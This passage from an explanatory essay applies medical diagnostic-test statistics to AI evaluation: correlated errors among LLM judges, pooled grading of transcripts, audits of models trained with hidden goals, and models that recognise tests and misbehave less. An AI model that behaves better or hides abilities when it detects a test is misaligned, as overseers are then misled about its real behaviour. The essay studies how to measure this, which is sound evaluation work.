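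Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated verdicts. On the balanced benchmark, this raised the share of intervals that contained the actual false acceptance rate to 90%. The method generally needs at least five verdicts per answer, and it relies on an assumption about how the chance of acceptance varies between answers. It also can't work if a judge always repeats its verdict, because the extra runs then add no information.

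### How much a panel of judges adds

Using judges from different companies doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference was the majority verdict of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, the panel has roughly as much information as

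effective number of judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent judges. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the effective number is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, included newer models. The judges had to choose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
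|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three strongest models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors were the most correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found, in a much larger set of models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In that paper, two models with no publicly known relationship gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

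Wrong reference labels could explain some of the correlation among strong judges. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge errs on a random 4% of cases. The judges would appear about 92% accurate, and their apparent mistakes would have a correlation of 0.46, even though their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels matter less. In Kohli's test, people often disagreed about the right answer, but even on the 179 clearest items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

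A panel with a higher effective number also isn't necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges in the table.

Unanimous verdicts can be wrong surprisingly often. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. The Dawid–Skene method didn't solve the problem, since it was right on 70.7% of the items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote.

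*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that the usual latent class method can give only a range of possible values unless the evaluator assumes that judges' mistakes are independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes checks that work even when mistakes are related, by finding every set of error rates that is logically compatible with the verdicts. For example, if two judges disagree on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases, they made at least 20 mistakes between them, so at least one of them was wrong on 10% or more of the cases. But two judges that always agree could both be wrong, so these checks can show that a panel is bad but not that it is good.

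The most reliable option is to treat the panel's majority verdict as a single grader and measure its sensitivity and specificity against human labels. The measured error rates then include the graders' shared mistakes, whatever their cause. The labelled sample should include unanimous cases, or the evaluator will repeat the error of discrepant analysis.

Each item should also count as one observation, however many judges vote on it. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs from one part of a benchmark and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. Counting every vote separately gave a significant result in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

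### Patients, prompts and models

A medical study can draw patients from the people who will later take the test, but AI evaluators often write the prompts themselves. The share of prompts on which a model misbehaves then depends partly on how provocative the prompts are. A corrected rate of 5% may be accurate for those prompts but give little idea of how often users will see the behaviour. Evaluators can instead sample prompts from real use, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. If they have to write prompts, they can report results for each type and weight the types by how common they are in use. Weighting more than doubled the Santa Clara estimate, which is a reason to publish the unweighted result too.

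It also matters whether the unit being tested is a transcript or a model. Suppose an audit catches 9 of 10 models known to have hidden goals. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Testing 1,000 transcripts from each model would make the results for those ten models more precise, but the sample would still contain only ten models.

The interval also assumes that the ten models are independent examples. Researchers usually create such models by training copies of one or two existing models, often with similar methods. If the audit's results on different copies had a correlation of 0.3, ten models would give only as much information as 2.7 independent ones. An audit could succeed on all ten by detecting a side effect of the training method, then fail on a model that acquired a hidden goal another way.

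Testing the audit on more known cases would help. If it missed one, it would need to catch 21 of 22 independent models before an evaluator could be 95% confident that the audit's sensitivity was above 80%. Money is probably better spent on models with different base models and training methods than on more copies of the same kind. Until then, "it caught 9 of the 10 models we built" is more accurate than "it has a sensitivity of 90%".

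AI models have some advantages over patients as test subjects. An evaluator can run the same model on the same prompt thousands of times, change one sentence to see its effect, or deliberately train a model to have a fault and check whether a test detects it. Doctors can't copy a patient or give someone a disease to check a test.

### Testing several transcripts at once

In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed a way to reduce the cost of testing army recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from several people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, while a positive one means testing each person separately. If the base rate is p and each group has k people, the expected number of tests per person is

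1/k + 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The first term is each person's share of the group test, and the rest is the chance that the group contains a positive case and everyone needs a second test.

| Base rate | Best group size | Tests per 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 59 |
| 1% | 11 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 15 | 14 |

Pooled testing looks attractive for rare misbehaviour. At a base rate of 0.5%, an evaluator could put 15 transcripts into each prompt and ask a judge whether any of them contains deception. Checking 10,000 transcripts would take about 1,400 calls to the judge, including a separate check of each transcript in the flagged groups.

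A blood test costs about the same however many people's blood is in the tube, but the price of a judge call depends on how much text the judge has to process. If the judge's instructions are 2,000 words long and each transcript is 500 words, pooling transcripts cuts the total text by about two thirds, because the judge processes the instructions far fewer times. With agent transcripts of 20,000 words, pooling cuts it by only about 1%.

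Pooling also requires the judge to detect one deceptive transcript among 14 honest ones as reliably as it would detect that transcript alone. Pooled blood tests can have a similar problem, because mixing the samples dilutes the positive one. Google DeepMind's activation probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a judge will be as sensitive to deception in a group of transcripts as in a single one. Pooling can also raise the false alarm rate. If the judge has a 2% chance of misreading each honest transcript, it will flag about 26% of the groups of 15 that contain no deception.

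An evaluator can test for both problems by hiding known positives in groups of different sizes and measuring sensitivity and specificity at each size. Pooling is more promising when one check can cover many runs with no more effort than it takes to cover one. For example, 15 agents could work one after another in the same test environment, and a program could then check whether any protected file had changed. The evaluator would examine the separate runs only if a file had changed. A changed file is just as easy to find after 15 runs as after one, as long as no later agent restores it and no agent's behaviour depends on what an earlier one did.

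### When a model recognises a test

Medical tests can affect what they measure. Some people's blood pressure rises in a doctor's office, so doctors may ask them to wear a monitor at home. Similarly, an AI model may behave better, or hide an ability, when its input looks like a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 0.1% when it does, and it recognises 80% of tests. A perfect grader would find misbehaviour in 0.48% of test runs, about a quarter of the rate in real use. The Rogan–Gladen correction wouldn't change this result, because the grader makes no mistakes. More runs and labels would only make the estimate of 0.48% more precise.

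Models can often tell tests from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both evaluations and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This alone doesn't show that recognising a test changes behaviour, but Anthropic found more direct evidence the same year. When it suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Newer, more capable models may be better at recognising tests.

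An evaluator can run the same kind of check on a new test by mixing its transcripts with real ones and asking the model which are which. If the model does little better than guessing, recognition is less likely to explain a good result, although the model could be concealing what it recognises. If it does much better, the evaluator can replace the most artificial prompts with material from real conversations. It may also help to compare runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The strongest check is to measure the behaviour again after release and have people label a random sample, so that the two rates don't match just because the grader made the same errors both times.

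### The case for keeping the medical framework

A raw score is generally right only if the grader makes no mistakes or its mistakes happen to cancel. An evaluator who leaves out the corrections because their assumptions are in doubt is therefore relying on a stronger assumption than a roughly known error rate, and readers are less likely to notice it.

Elie and Coste's results for the smear test suggest that variation in a test's accuracy can be more manageable than some medical researchers think. They describe researchers who consider accuracy "unpredictable" because it may depend on too many factors. Elie and Coste examined eight characteristics of the women or the setting, and several seemed to affect the smear test's accuracy. When they analysed the characteristics together, only three had independent effects on sensitivity or specificity: the result of a virus test, the setting and the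 woman's age. Smoking and education had seemed to matter only because they were related to those three.

An evaluator can do a similar analysis by recording the length, subject, language and source model of each labelled output, then checking which of these factors affect the grader's errors. If only one or two do, it may be enough to measure error rates separately for the groups they define. Many more factors may matter for language models than for smear tests, and a small calibration set could miss some.

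When an error rate remains uncertain, the same equations show how much the conclusion depends on it. In the earlier deception example, one more or one fewer false alarm among 100 honest transcripts changed the corrected rate by about a percentage point. An evaluator who can't narrow the range of plausible false positive rates should publish the corrected rate at each end of the range, along with the evidence for that range.
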